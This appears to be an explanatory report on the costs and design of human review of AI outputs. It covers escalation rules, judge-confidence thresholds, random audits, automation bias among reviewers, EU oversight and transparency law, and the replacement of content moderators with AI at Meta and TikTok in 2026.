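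On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. If the model's attempt costs M, the review R and the expert's own work H, and the model's version beats the human one with probability w, the expected cost of trying the model once is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

The cost includes an expert's review every time, plus the expert doing the full job whenever the model fails. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons, the average cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. That is 15% less than the $361 it costs to have the expert do the job without the model.

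The expert could instead keep asking for new attempts until one succeeds. This takes 1 / w attempts on average, so the cost is (M + R) / w, which is the pipeline formula with a single stage. Each figure below is the unaided expert's time or cost divided by the time or cost of working with the model, so a figure under 1 means that working with the model took longer or cost more.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Cost, one try | Speed, retrying | Cost, retrying |
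|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.63 |

Both strategies break even when the win rate, w, equals (M + R) / H, which is about 24% for cost and slightly over 27% for time. GPT-4o's win rate is well below both thresholds. Although a single GPT-4o attempt costs about 7 cents, retrying repeatedly costs nearly twice as much as doing the work by hand.

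The retrying figures look too optimistic because they use one average win rate for all tasks, and a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, so an expert who kept retrying one of the rest would never get a usable output. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the figures are also too pessimistic in another way, because the expert can adjust the prompt after a failure and reviewing gets faster with practice.

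The calculation also overstates the cost of using GPT-5, because it treats every output that lost to the human version as unusable. When other experts rated a set of these outputs, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's, and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the losses, the cost with GPT-5 would drop from $307 to about $151.

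About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Patwardhan and colleagues assume in their formula that the reviewer catches every one, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of such mistakes. They also note that median wages understate what their experts, who average 14 years of experience, would charge. This hardly affects the ratios, because a higher wage raises the cost of both reviewing and doing the work.

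Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If a tie counts as good enough and the model's attempt costs $2, trying once costs $2 + $86 + 0.151 × $361, or about $143. That is 60% less than the $361 for an expert to do the work, and review accounts for 60% of the remaining cost.

Even if the model never failed, review would still cost $88, about a quarter of the original cost. Any further savings would have to come from shorter or fewer reviews. The 109-minute estimate may be too high for an expert checking their own task, because the graders were seeing the task for the first time and had several versions to compare.

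Experts seem to save less in practice than the formula predicts. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) timed experts using AI on the same 220 tasks, including time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. These experts took about 23% less time than experts working alone. Some of the gain may have gone into quality rather than speed. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model tested on its own, matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work.

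In the same paper, GLM 5.2's output was worth $74.19 per task on average, counting failures as zero, and $72.27 after deducting the cost of running the model. A language model judged which outputs had failed, so the calculation includes no human review time. GDPval's reviews cost $86 on average, which is more than the entire benefit, although the two averages weight occupations differently.

### Set-up costs

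Before review starts, somebody has to write guidelines, find and train reviewers, and collect the documents they will check outputs against. If this setup costs S and the pipeline produces U usable outputs, it adds S / U to the cost of each one.

For a small project, S / U can exceed everything else. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* puts the preparation at about five person-months. The researchers wrote three sets of guidelines, read 2,398 fact-checking articles to find 427 suitable ones, collected 280 rebuttals of common myths from NGOs, and wrote the hateful posts. At 160 hours a month, that is 800 hours for 324 replies. Each reply therefore took about two and a half hours of preparation, compared with eight minutes for the expert's review. An NGO answering real posts wouldn't need to write the posts itself, and it could use the same guidelines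 and documents for years. Over 10,000 replies, the same 800 hours would add less than five minutes to each.

The 2020 classifier also cost money to train. It learned largely from the non-experts' scores, and scoring the whole pool took about 54 hours, or $650 at $12 an hour. If the classifier saves 8 seconds of a $50-an-hour operator's time per reply, it would need to help produce about 5,800 replies to recover that cost. If it saves 61 seconds per reply, as on the second reading, about 760 would be enough.

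Finding the experts can be a large part of S. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years of experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Some employers shift part of this cost onto reviewers by not paying them for training, which keeps it out of the organisation's cost per usable output. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training time and low wages among the workers' grievances.

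## Sending only some outputs to people

If an expert reads every output, a pipeline can't cost less than the expert's pay, however good the model becomes. An organisation can spend less by letting an automated filter decide most cases and sending only some to a person. It then has to choose which outputs to send, and find out how many bad ones got through without a person reading them.

### When a review is worth its price

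An output is worth escalating when

expected loss from the automated decision > cost of the review + expected loss from the reviewer's own errors

An expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose an NGO estimates that publishing a harmful reply does $100 of damage and discarding a usable one costs only $2, because the model can write another. An expert's review costs $1, and the expert misses one harmful reply in ten but never rejects a usable one.

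If a draft has a 2% chance of being harmful, publishing it unread costs 0.02 × $100, or $2, on average. Discarding it unread costs 0.98 × $2, or $1.96. Reviewing it costs $1 plus 0.02 × 0.10 × $100, or $1.20 in total, so the expert should read it. The table shows the same calculations for an invented day's output of 1,000 drafts.

| Chance of harm | Drafts | Publish unread | Discard unread | Expert review | Saved by review |
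|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | $0.50 | $1.99 | $1.05 | Nothing |
| 1.5% | 150 | $1.50 | $1.97 | $1.15 | $0.35 |
| 2% | 100 | $2.00 | $1.96 | $1.20 | $0.76 |
| 5% | 100 | $5.00 | $1.90 | $1.50 | $0.40 |
| 30% | 150 | $30.00 | $1.40 | $4.00 | Nothing |

The expert should read drafts whose chance of harm is between about 1.1% and 8.3%. Below that range, a review costs more than the harm it prevents, and above it, the NGO is better off discarding the draft.

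Suppose the expert has only two hours a day. At $50 an hour, a $1 review takes 72 seconds, so the expert can read 100 drafts, though 350 are worth reviewing. Reviewing the 2% group is the best use of that time and saves $76 a day. The NGO now publishes the 1.5% drafts unread and discards the 5% drafts. The limit has the same effect as raising the cost of each review. Adding 50 cents, for example, would narrow the range worth reviewing from 1.1%–8.3% to about 1.7%–4.2%. Spending the two hours on 100 of the riskiest drafts would cost $260 more than discarding them.

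The upper end of the range depends on how easy the output is to replace. If discarding a usable answer costs $50 because somebody is waiting for it, the expert should read everything from 1.1% to about 82%. The expert's accuracy matters just as much. If discarding a usable answer costs the original $2, an expert who missed half of the harmful drafts wouldn't be worth paying $1 to review any draft.

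### How far to trust a judge's confidence

The rule needs a probability of error for each output, and the automated judge is the obvious source. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work that cut labelling costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the items where the model's confidence was lowest.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It compared pairs of responses, and the system sent a pair to GPT-6 whenever JEV's confidence was below 0.9. GPT-6 costs 277 times as much per judgment. On 1,610 new pairs, the system escalated 31.5%, which included 85% of JEV's errors. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as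 much.

GPT-6 did the review that an organisation might give to a person, so the accuracy figure doesn't carry over to human review. The 85% figure does, because it depends only on which cases JEV was unsure about. The workload is harder to predict. The same threshold escalated 25% of pairs from one benchmark and 65% from a harder one, and the higher rate could give an expert with a fixed number of hours more pairs than they can review.

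The same confidence score can also mean different things in different models. Judging one pair at a time, JEV made 12% to 21% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 53% to 68% of its errors at that level, so a threshold of 0.9 would let more than half of its errors through without human review. An organisation therefore has to set the threshold using its own labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that with about 100 labels, a threshold that looked good enough on average had a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced that risk to about 5%.

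Some errors come with high confidence whatever the threshold. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, and 1.5% of the time when the better one was. On 200 general responses with no reference text, JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, little better than chance, although its average confidence was 0.91. Two GPT models did about as badly. A reply to hate speech with no source attached is probably more like those responses than like the tasks where confidence was a useful guide to accuracy.

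### Disagreement between models

Running several models on the same output gives a signal that doesn't depend on any one model's estimate of itself. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it in a project on what mathematics tutors do. Two education experts had drafted a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for 29 kinds of tutoring move. Six models from six developers then labelled 6,595 tutor remarks by the first draft of the codebook, and the researchers scored the disagreement on each remark:

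D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models choosing a given label and n is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. A five-to-one split gives 0.25, and an even split between two labels gives 0.39.

Each expert labelled 60 contested remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from the experts' answers. The experts also tried two other ways of giving advice. The six models then applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 other remarks the experts had already labelled.

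| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | n/a | 53.4% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled contested remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

The experts had finished their six months of work before they spent the three hours, so the three hours didn't really replace the six months. No version of the codebook came from experts labelling randomly chosen remarks, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from picking contested ones. In a separate check on 825 remarks, the more three models disagreed, the less often their majority label was right, which supports using disagreement as a signal.

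*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also proposes sending people the texts that models disagree about. The study's human coders tended to disagree about those texts too, so an expert reviewing them will see many cases with no agreed answer. A new rule in the written policy settles all similar cases rather than the single case a label settles, which may be why the codebook improved so much from only 120 labels.

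Sending experts only the outputs on which models disagree would miss errors that all the models share, such as a false statistic that every model accepts.

### Choosing by what a reviewer could change

An output can be risky and still be a poor use of an expert's time, as the 30% drafts in the NGO example were. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, build this into a score:

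review value = chance of error × ease of correction × seriousness / cost of review

A wrong number gets 1 for ease of correction, because the right number is in the source, and 1 for seriousness. An answer that overstates the scope of a finding gets 0.09 for ease of correction and 2 for seriousness. An answer with a 90% chance of overstating the scope therefore scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2, or about 0.16. One with a 50% chance of containing a wrong number scores 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 0.50, so it goes to a reviewer first.

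Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. The budget covered 144 reviews.

| Result | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers reviewed | 142 | 144 |
| Reviewed answers with a correction available in the data | 43 | 102 |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88% | 72% |

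Both rankings found close to the most wrong answers possible with 144 reviews, but the ranking by value found far more that could be corrected, because it skipped hard cases. It left all the overstated claims unread, and when Park and colleagues weighted errors by seriousness, it left more of the total damage in place than the ranking by risk did.

No people took part in the test. A program decided which answers had a definite correction, and an answer without one counted as uncorrected even after a review. This rule makes sense if a reviewer can only correct an answer or let it stand. An NGO operator can also delete a reply, and deleting it takes no longer when the fault is subtle. For replaceable drafts, ease of correction should therefore count for little in the score.

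### Several experts with limited hours

Most of this work grew out of older research on classifiers that could decline to answer. The early systems passed a case on whenever the classifier had low confidence. Later researchers objected that this doesn't help if the person receiving the case would do no better, and developed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates how well the person would do. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the example of moderating satirical posts, on the grounds that people would probably understand their context better than a machine would.

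When several experts have limited time, choosing the best reviewer for each case separately may not give the most correct decisions overall. Suppose two cases come in, and Ana and Ben each have time for one. On the first case, Ana would be right 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. Giving Ana the first case and Ben the second yields 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions on average, but swapping the cases yields 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

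Alves, Leitão and colleagues automated this kind of assignment in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their system learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right on a given kind of case, and its training gives more weight to more serious mistakes. A solver then assigns cases in batches, keeping within each person's daily quota. The system needs only one expert's verdict on each past case, whereas earlier methods mostly needed every expert's verdict on every case, which few organisations have.

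The method was tested with a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts on artificial bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts made mistakes according to a formula, which probably made them easier to predict than real people. An organisation with two or three experts may also have too few past decisions to learn from, though it could still apply the idea roughly by sending medical claims to the clinician and legal ones to the lawyer.

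### Why accepted outputs need random checks

A pipeline that sends only doubtful outputs to people has no record of its confident mistakes. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform with this problem, where a post that the algorithm doesn't send for review never gets a human label, so the algorithm can't learn from it. Wrongly accepted outputs are also missing from the statistics unless a user complains.

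Experts who review only the drafts a filter escalates can't tell how many harmful drafts it missed. Suppose a filter accepts 8,000 of 10,000 drafts and escalates the other 2,000, and experts find 300 harmful drafts among those. They also read 400 of the accepted drafts, picked at random, and find 4 harmful ones. Each sampled draft represents 20 accepted ones, so an estimated 80 harmful drafts were published, and the filter caught 300 of about 380, or 79%. Because the experts found only 4 harmful drafts in the sample, the true number published could be anywhere from about 20 to 200.

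The automated judge's ratings can make an estimate from such a sample more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes two-stage sampling: the judge rates every output, and people rate a random part of them. If the judge's average is 4.2 out of 5, and people rate the sampled outputs 0.3 lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.9. The correction stays valid however bad the judge is, because the organisation chose at random which outputs people would rate, but a good judge makes the result more precise.

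The number of human ratings needed follows from Kim's variance formula, rearranged here:

human ratings = N / (1 + (N / n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

N is the number of outputs the judge rates, and n* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. R² measures how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 outputs. The formula gives 2,000 / (1 + 9 / 0.3), or about 65 human ratings. If the judge rates only 400 outputs, it gives about 92. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the number can't fall below 200 × 0.3, which is 60.

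Putting more of the human ratings where the judge is weak also helps. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 outputs are split evenly between a kind the judge rates accurately (R² of 0.8) and a kind it rates poorly (0.3). The cheapest design uses 94 human ratings, 61 of them on the second kind. The saving over an even spread was modest, at most 12.9% in Kim's comparisons.

Auditing for rare harm takes far more ratings. To measure a harm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, an organisation would need about 1,520 human ratings without a judge. A judge that predicts human ratings with an R² of 0.7 could reduce that to about 460, but it is unlikely to predict so well among the outputs it has accepted. It gave them all the same verdict, so only differences in its scores can help. The organisation has to estimate the R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the audit will be too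 small.

### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

All these calculations treat the reviewer as an independent check. A reviewer who has already seen the filter's verdict may not be one.

For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2024 with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The experiment used 48 real proposals from a competition on fair access to health care. The screeners were 72 experts (staff, judges and others connected with MIT Solve) and 156 community screeners, mostly business students. They marked each proposal pass or fail on five criteria. Three were fairly factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

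Each screener worked under two of three conditions: unaided, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and with the recommendation and reasons for it. The table gives the share of proposals they passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 44% |
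| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had advice from GPT-4, counting both kinds of advice together. On subjective criteria, adding reasons made them follow the advice 12 points more often. Reasons made no clear difference on factual criteria, perhaps because screeners could look up the facts. The advice influenced experts about as much as it influenced the other screeners.

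Screeners shifted towards failing proposals because the researchers had set GPT-4 to be strict, and it passed only 42% of them. When it recommended a pass, screeners became more lenient. If a filter approved too much, the same tendency to follow its recommendations would lead reviewers to approve harmful outputs.

Following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows which proposals deserved to pass. Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with ratings from outside judges. By those ratings, screeners who saw only GPT-4's recommendation chose better proposals than unaided screeners did, so the recommendations may have been useful. Adding GPT-4's reasons made screeners more likely to follow its advice, but they chose worse proposals than those who saw only the recommendation. The web page also showed a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal, and people with more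 time might have relied on the advice less.

Model suggestions also influence people who label data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers' labels overlapped more with a model's when the workers had seen its suggestions. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who read a model's explanations agreed more with the model, and therefore with one another. A manager who tracks only kappa would mistake that agreement for better reviewing. If the organisation uses those labels to test the model, the model's accuracy will look higher than it is.

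### People who make good drafts worse

Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks from their professions, which they did either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experienced people from the same fields graded the results on a seven-point scale. On analysis and writing tasks, participants averaged 3.52 working alone and 4.34 with a model.

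The model's strength made no visible difference to that second figure. People with an early, small model and people with one of the best both ended up at about 4.35. The models' answers, graded without any human involvement, improved steadily with size, and the best averaged over 6. People had therefore improved the weak models' drafts but apparently made the strong models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that people can improve only drafts that are slightly better than their own work.

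They had a reason to try, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. But they were using the models to do a task, not reviewing finished drafts, so some may never have asked for a complete answer. Experts do better in some settings, and readers mostly preferred the NGO operators' and fact-checkers' heavily edited replies to GPT-4o mini's drafts. An organisation can find out whether editing improves its drafts by having someone compare edited and unedited versions without knowing which is which. It should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

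### Judging first

The simplest way to keep reviewers from deferring to the model is to hide its verdict until they have recorded their own. Several of the MIT Solve screeners asked for this in interviews afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, annotators decided without seeing the model's verdict, and an expert later reviewed the cases where the two differed. The model still caught things the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

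The evidence for making people commit to a judgement before they see a recommendation is fairly good but not uniform. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. In five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, none of three measures of this kind reduced the bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

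Judging first also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole job instead of glancing at a proposed answer, but the extra time may be well spent. In the tutoring project, experts improved the codebook far more when they labelled remarks without seeing the models' answers than when they edited a model's proposals, though it took them three times as long. *Double Triangle Annotation* describes a quicker compromise, in which reviewers see two conflicting model outputs and have to choose between them instead of just agreeing with one suggestion.

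If the queue contains only drafts the filter flagged, reviewers will soon learn to expect a fault, even when the verdict is hidden. Mixing in randomly chosen accepted drafts, without marking them, removes that clue and also provides the audit. If the NGO's expert spent 20 of the 100 daily reviews on accepted drafts, that would make 600 in a 30-day month. Finding no harmful drafts among them would put the true rate of harmful drafts among those the filter accepts below about 0.5%, but the expert would review 20 fewer flagged drafts a day.

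## Choosing filters when a wrong output can do harm

In the escalation example, an expert's review cost $1 and a harmful published reply cost $100. Few organisations have figures like these, and the $1 doesn't include the effect on the expert of reading hateful text all day. In practice, an organisation has to judge how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and who would be responsible for it. Those judgments can lead to different arrangements.

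### How bad a mistake is, and how long it lasts

Few pieces of text can do more harm than a chatbot's bad reply about mental health. Jafari and colleagues note that the consequences can include reinforced delusions, over-reliance on the chatbot and even death. Some of the harm takes months or years to appear.

Blocking a doubtful reply can also do harm when the reply was acceptable (a false reject). A chatbot that gives a person in distress only a generic disclaimer may leave them feeling dismissed, and in a crisis it may fail to direct them to help.

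An organisation can only undo mistakes it knows about. People often notice and complain when a platform removes their posts, so the platform can restore them, but a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never realise it was bad. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 replies a day and passes 50 harmful ones. If a complaint reveals the fault on the first day, 50 people have received a harmful reply, compared with 700 if the fault takes two weeks to come to light.

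### Volume and speed

Large platforms can't have people read everything. The non-expert reviewers in 2020 took 35 seconds to score a pair, so one person working two to three hours a day would score about 200 to 300 pairs. At that rate, a platform with a million new posts a day would need between 3,200 and 4,900 reviewers to read each post once. Longer shifts would reduce that number but would be harder on the reviewers.

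Speed matters most for material that spreads quickly. A false accept of such material reaches more people every hour, so a mediocre filter that acts immediately can prevent more harm than a careful reviewer who acts the next day. Organisations reviewing a model's drafts rarely face this problem, because nobody else sees a draft until they release it.

Removing people from a high-volume system has drawbacks too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on software. According to the European Commission's 2020 impact assessment for its new platform law, wrongful removals and user appeals increased.

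### Local context and consistency

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be "sacrificed" and hanged. A news outlet posted the video on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke Meta's rules, and the company's policy and subject specialists then decided that it did not. Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions, agreed with the specialists.

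Taken literally, the speech called for killings. Recognizing it as political rhetoric took some knowledge of the crisis and of how politicians there talk. Having a person review it wasn't enough, because one of the two reviewers got it wrong by the standard Meta eventually applied. Settling the question took specialist knowledge and time, which a platform can give to only a few cases.

Software is more consistent than human reviewers. A model with a fixed policy and settings will usually treat two similar posts alike, whereas the decision on the Pakistani video at first depended on who reviewed it. Consistency is most valuable when the rule is clear and fairness is largely a matter of applying it equally. If the rule is bad, or the model misapplies it in some language, a consistent model will repeat the same mistake.

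### What the work does to reviewers

Levi and colleagues give reviewers' well-being as one reason to automate, citing documented harm to people who view disturbing material all day at work. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by US moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't establish how many of them the work had made ill.

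*Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* describes how the 2021 counter-narrative project tried to protect its three interns, who reviewed hateful posts and replies over 18 weeks. Before the work began, the researchers explained its social purpose. They told the interns to work no more than two to three hours a day, take regular breaks and adjust their workload as needed. The interns could report distress at weekly meetings. Three people are too few to show whether these measures prevented harm, but the measures cost little and any organisation could copy them. The main drawback is that the work takes longer. Eight hours of review a day would need about three people working three hours each, though they could spend the rest of the day on other tasks.

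Machines can screen the worst material first, since software can't be traumatised, but critics reply that the cases left for people may then be the most disturbing ones. A filter can reduce the total number of disturbing items people see and still increase the number each reviewer sees. In an invented example, ten reviewers each check 100 items a day, and 50 of the 1,000 items are very disturbing, so each reviewer sees five on average. A filter then takes over 800 items, including 30 of the disturbing ones, so people see 20 disturbing items a day instead of 50. But if the employer keeps only two reviewers for the remaining 200 items, each sees an average of ten disturbing items a day, twice as many as before.

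The filter reduced the total harm but concentrated it on two people. If the employer kept four reviewers on half shifts, each would again see five harmful items. Replacing part of each reviewer's queue with ordinary items would also help, and random audits already supply such items. If the employer uses the whole saving to cut jobs, it can't claim that the filter protects the remaining staff.

Only some of the cases that are hard for a filter to classify are upsetting to review. Satire and political rhetoric may be hard to classify, but neither is especially upsetting to read. Somebody may have to watch footage of a killing, however, to decide whether it is propaganda or news. An organisation should therefore check what its filter escalates before assuming that the filter makes reviewers' work less distressing.

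Filters help NGO operators less, because an operator has to read a hateful post to answer it. Better filtering only spares them from reading bad drafts.

### Who answers for the decision

Organisations often keep a person in a pipeline so that somebody is responsible for the result. That person needs enough time, information and authority to overrule the machine, because without these they are there mainly to take the blame.

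The European Union's AI Act puts part of this into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
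- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

These powers have to be proportionate to the risk, and the article doesn't require a person to read every output. Its provision on automation bias is fairly weak, because requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias is less demanding than having them record a judgment before they see the machine's.

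The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates, set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, are:

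| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | Employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, courts | December 2, 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by the laws in Annex I | Products already subject to EU product-safety rules | August 2, 2028 |

Content moderation isn't on the Annex III list, and the Commission concluded in May 2026 that the list needed no immediate changes. An NGO that uses a model to draft counter-narratives is therefore unlikely to fall under Article 14. A mental-health chatbot might fall under it if it counts as a regulated medical product.

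The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, has applied in full since February 2024 and lets platforms make the first decision about a post automatically. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, users then have at least six months to challenge the decision free of charge. They can contest removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions and limits on earning money from their content, and someone who reported a post can contest the platform's decision to leave it up. Platforms can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions.

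Supervision doesn't require a person to read each complaint, so a platform could presumably let software prepare the decisions. Appeals also correct only the mistakes that somebody contests, so they work much better for wrongful removals than for harmful advice in a private chat.

### Reporting how often the software is wrong

The DSA also requires companies to publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools (Article 15, reproduced by Prighter). Most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language (Article 42, also reproduced by Prighter). They must also state how many people moderate in each language and describe those people's qualifications, training and support. The reference to support is one of the few places where the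 law touches on reviewers' welfare.

Companies used to publish these reports in incompatible formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use a common template, due at the end of February 2026. Readers can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms made about, for example, scams or the protection of minors.

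Automated systems are easier to compare by how many decisions they make than by how accurate those decisions are. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* explains that counting decisions can't reveal mistakes, because the system records every decision as if it were correct. To measure accuracy, someone has to judge a sample of the decisions.

Appeal results alone don't show how often a filter is wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 20,000. The error rate could be reported as 2% of all removals or 40% of appealed ones. The true rate for all removals is at least 2%, since some people with a good case never appeal, but it is probably below 40%, because people who appeal tend to have better cases. Neither figure covers harmful posts that the software missed.

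### What the platforms did in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. It said the new systems would more accurately find and remove severe violations, such as scams and illegal content. Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios, reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June.

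The 90% in the headline of The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) is a target for specific content formats. The article relays a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for those formats by the end of the year. That is a share of the workload, not of the staff. If the remaining tenth consists of difficult cases, it could take far more than a tenth of the old working hours.

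Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including people on the integrity teams that deal with hate speech and incitement, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) covers a further round at TikTok in July, with media reports of cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe as well as Singapore. In August, Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs at the two companies affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies were counting on AI but also moving some of the work elsewhere, so software didn't replace every lost job. Dismissed TikTok moderators are fighting the cuts, and Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, describes moderators as the platform's "front line".

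Some Meta employees think the change has gone badly. They told the Guardian in November that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that users also find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

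Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose 10% of human moderators' removals are wrong in every language. The AI is wrong in 8% of removals in the major languages, which account for 90% of all removals, and in 15% of removals in other languages. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15%, or 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of the other languages would suffer 50% more wrongful removals. These numbers are invented, but they show why the DSA's breakdown by language matters more than a global average. That breakdown covers only official EU languages, so it leaves out languages such as Sinhala.

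APC, a network of digital-rights groups, makes a similar objection on behalf of South Asia, where online abuse has sometimes quickly led to persecution offline. It cites X as a warning, because Elon Musk dismantled much of the company's safety operation after taking over in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common, and those for transgender people 62%. But X also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its attitude to moderation, so the increase can't be attributed to staff cuts alone. APC also criticises the old arrangement, which it says depended on underpaid workers and outsourced trauma.

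Heer's post describes how people object when a company exposes moderators to the worst content on the internet, but also when it replaces them with software that nobody can hold to account. Heer thinks Meta will be criticized either way, but adds that its own decisions made the platforms too large to manage. A company could combine the two approaches by automating review of the most graphic and obvious material and using some of the savings to hire better-paid specialists for the languages where its software does worst.

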